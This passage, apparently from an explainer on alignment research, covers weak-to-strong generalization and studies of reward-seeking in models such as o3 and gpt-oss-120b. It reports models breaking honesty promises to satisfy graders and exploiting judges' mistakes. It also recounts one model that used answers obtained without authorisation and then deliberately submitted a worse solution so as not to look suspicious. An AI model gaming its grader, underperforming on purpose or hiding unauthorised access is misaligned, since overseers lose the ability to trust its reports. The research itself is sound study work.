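PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

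If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the student 75 and the ceiling 90, the PGR is 15/30, or 50 per cent. A student that is only as good as its supervisor has a PGR of zero, and a worse one has a negative PGR.

Burns and colleagues found that students usually did better than their supervisors. When a model at about the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, the student performed almost as well as GPT-3.5. To get this result, the researchers added a term to the training loss that strengthens the student's confidence in its own answers, so that it can depart from the supervisor's. This helps only if the student is right when their answers differ.

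Later work found conditions that make the method less effective. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), a model with 7 billion parameters improved much more with a supervisor of the same size than with one of 1.5 billion. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested image classifiers on photographs degraded in 19 ways. For 11 of these, the student did worse than its supervisor, so the PGR was negative. An agent that outgrows its guide is likely to face both problems, since the gap in ability widens and the agent reaches unfamiliar situations.

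The student's advantage seems to depend on what it has already learned. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses the weak supervisor's answers as a way to draw out the strong model's latent knowledge, and *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examines the role of pretraining. A large language model may already have learned roughly what a correct answer looks like, so a few wrong labels need not corrupt its answers. A robot policy that starts from random weights has no such knowledge.

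A guide's mistakes also matter more in reinforcement learning. In these experiments, the student learns from a fixed set of answers, so it gains nothing by looking for questions that the supervisor gets wrong. An agent trained on a judge's scores chooses what the judge sees, and it gets more reward whenever it finds behaviour that the judge overrates. A strong model can therefore avoid copying a weak guide's mistakes when it learns from fixed answers, but learn to exploit them in reinforcement learning.

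### Whether training teaches a model to please its grader

Byrnes's worry about undetected lies would be more pressing if training taught models to reason about their graders, which researchers call *reward-seeking*. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking. The CoastRunners boat hacked its reward without having any concept of reward. A coding model seeks reward without hacking it if it decides not to fake its test results because a grader would probably notice. Since that model behaves as intended, its behaviour alone doesn't distinguish it from a model that isn't seeking reward.

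Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measured reward-seeking by training two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents about what different authorities prefer. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. If the copies behave differently, the direction of the difference shows whether the model follows the grader or the leadership.

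Stating the preferences in the prompt might not have worked, because a capable model might not believe them or might recognise the test. In one case where the preferences were visible, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between user and grader as a test and sided with the user.

Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that improved its abilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could finish the work only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it did.

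| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards completion | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version was much more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted, even when the company's leadership wanted the opposite. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend across 14 coding evaluations that used invented preferences about harmless matters, such as which kind of quotation mark to use. The model increasingly sided with the grader over other authorities, but its choices changed little when the conflict was between two other authorities. The size of the trend varied between evaluations.

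They also compared OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat on tests. The original shifted towards the grader's preference by 33 points on average, and the cheating version by 86. This suggests that learning to reward hack can make a model more responsive to its grader in general.

These results fit Byrnes's argument that penalties may teach a model what gets caught. Højmark and colleagues also cite an example from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos, in which a model that had obtained the correct answers without authorisation deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This falls far short of planning over months to escape correction. But an LLM that judges such a model has to account for the possibility that the model is tailoring its output to the judge.

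In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not reproduce the main finding. This was one person's course project, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model seek reward.

Training diversity may be part of the explanation. *Physics of RL*, which uses a simple mathematical model, suggests that reward-seeking is more likely to emerge when training is more diverse. Even if a model rarely reasons about reward at first, enough diversity can make that reasoning dominant. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

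Training an agent in more varied environments could favour reward-seeking. Suppose training consists of 1,000 episodes spread evenly over 100 environments. The agent can practise a trick that works in only one environment for 10 episodes, whereas working out what the grader will reward could help in all 1,000. With two environments, the agent could practise the trick for 500 episodes, so the general strategy would have much less of an advantage.

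This complicates the usual remedy for goal misgeneralisation, which is to vary the training environments. Putting the cheese in different places teaches a mouse to look for cheese, because going to the corner no longer reliably earns reward. But an agent that correctly guesses what each grader rewards will earn high reward in every new environment, so adding environments creates no training pressure to change its strategy. The problem arises only for agents that can represent a grader, which the mouse and the pen-spinning hand cannot do.

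### Using current models to align later ones

Some researchers hope that well-behaved LLMs will help align the more dangerous agents that come after them. People could also limit what those agents can do during the alignment work. One commenter on Byrnes's post notes that developers can reset an AI system's memory, which makes it harder for the system to learn to get around its restrictions.

Byrnes doubts that this help will arrive in time. He points out that capable people could already be working on safe rewards for such agents, but perhaps a thousand times more money and effort goes into making the agents more powerful. He sees no reason why the priorities would change if LLMs did the research. Alignment research is also hard to reward correctly, because a convincing answer can be wrong.

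The plan also requires the LLMs to remain trustworthy as developers train them with more reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues studied versions of o3 without safety training, so their results don't show how reliable a finished model would be, but their method could help developers find out. Before using an LLM as a judge, developers could train two copies of it on opposite accounts of what its own grader rewards, then have both score the same attempts. If the scores differed, the judge's beliefs about its grader would be affecting the guidance it gave the agent.
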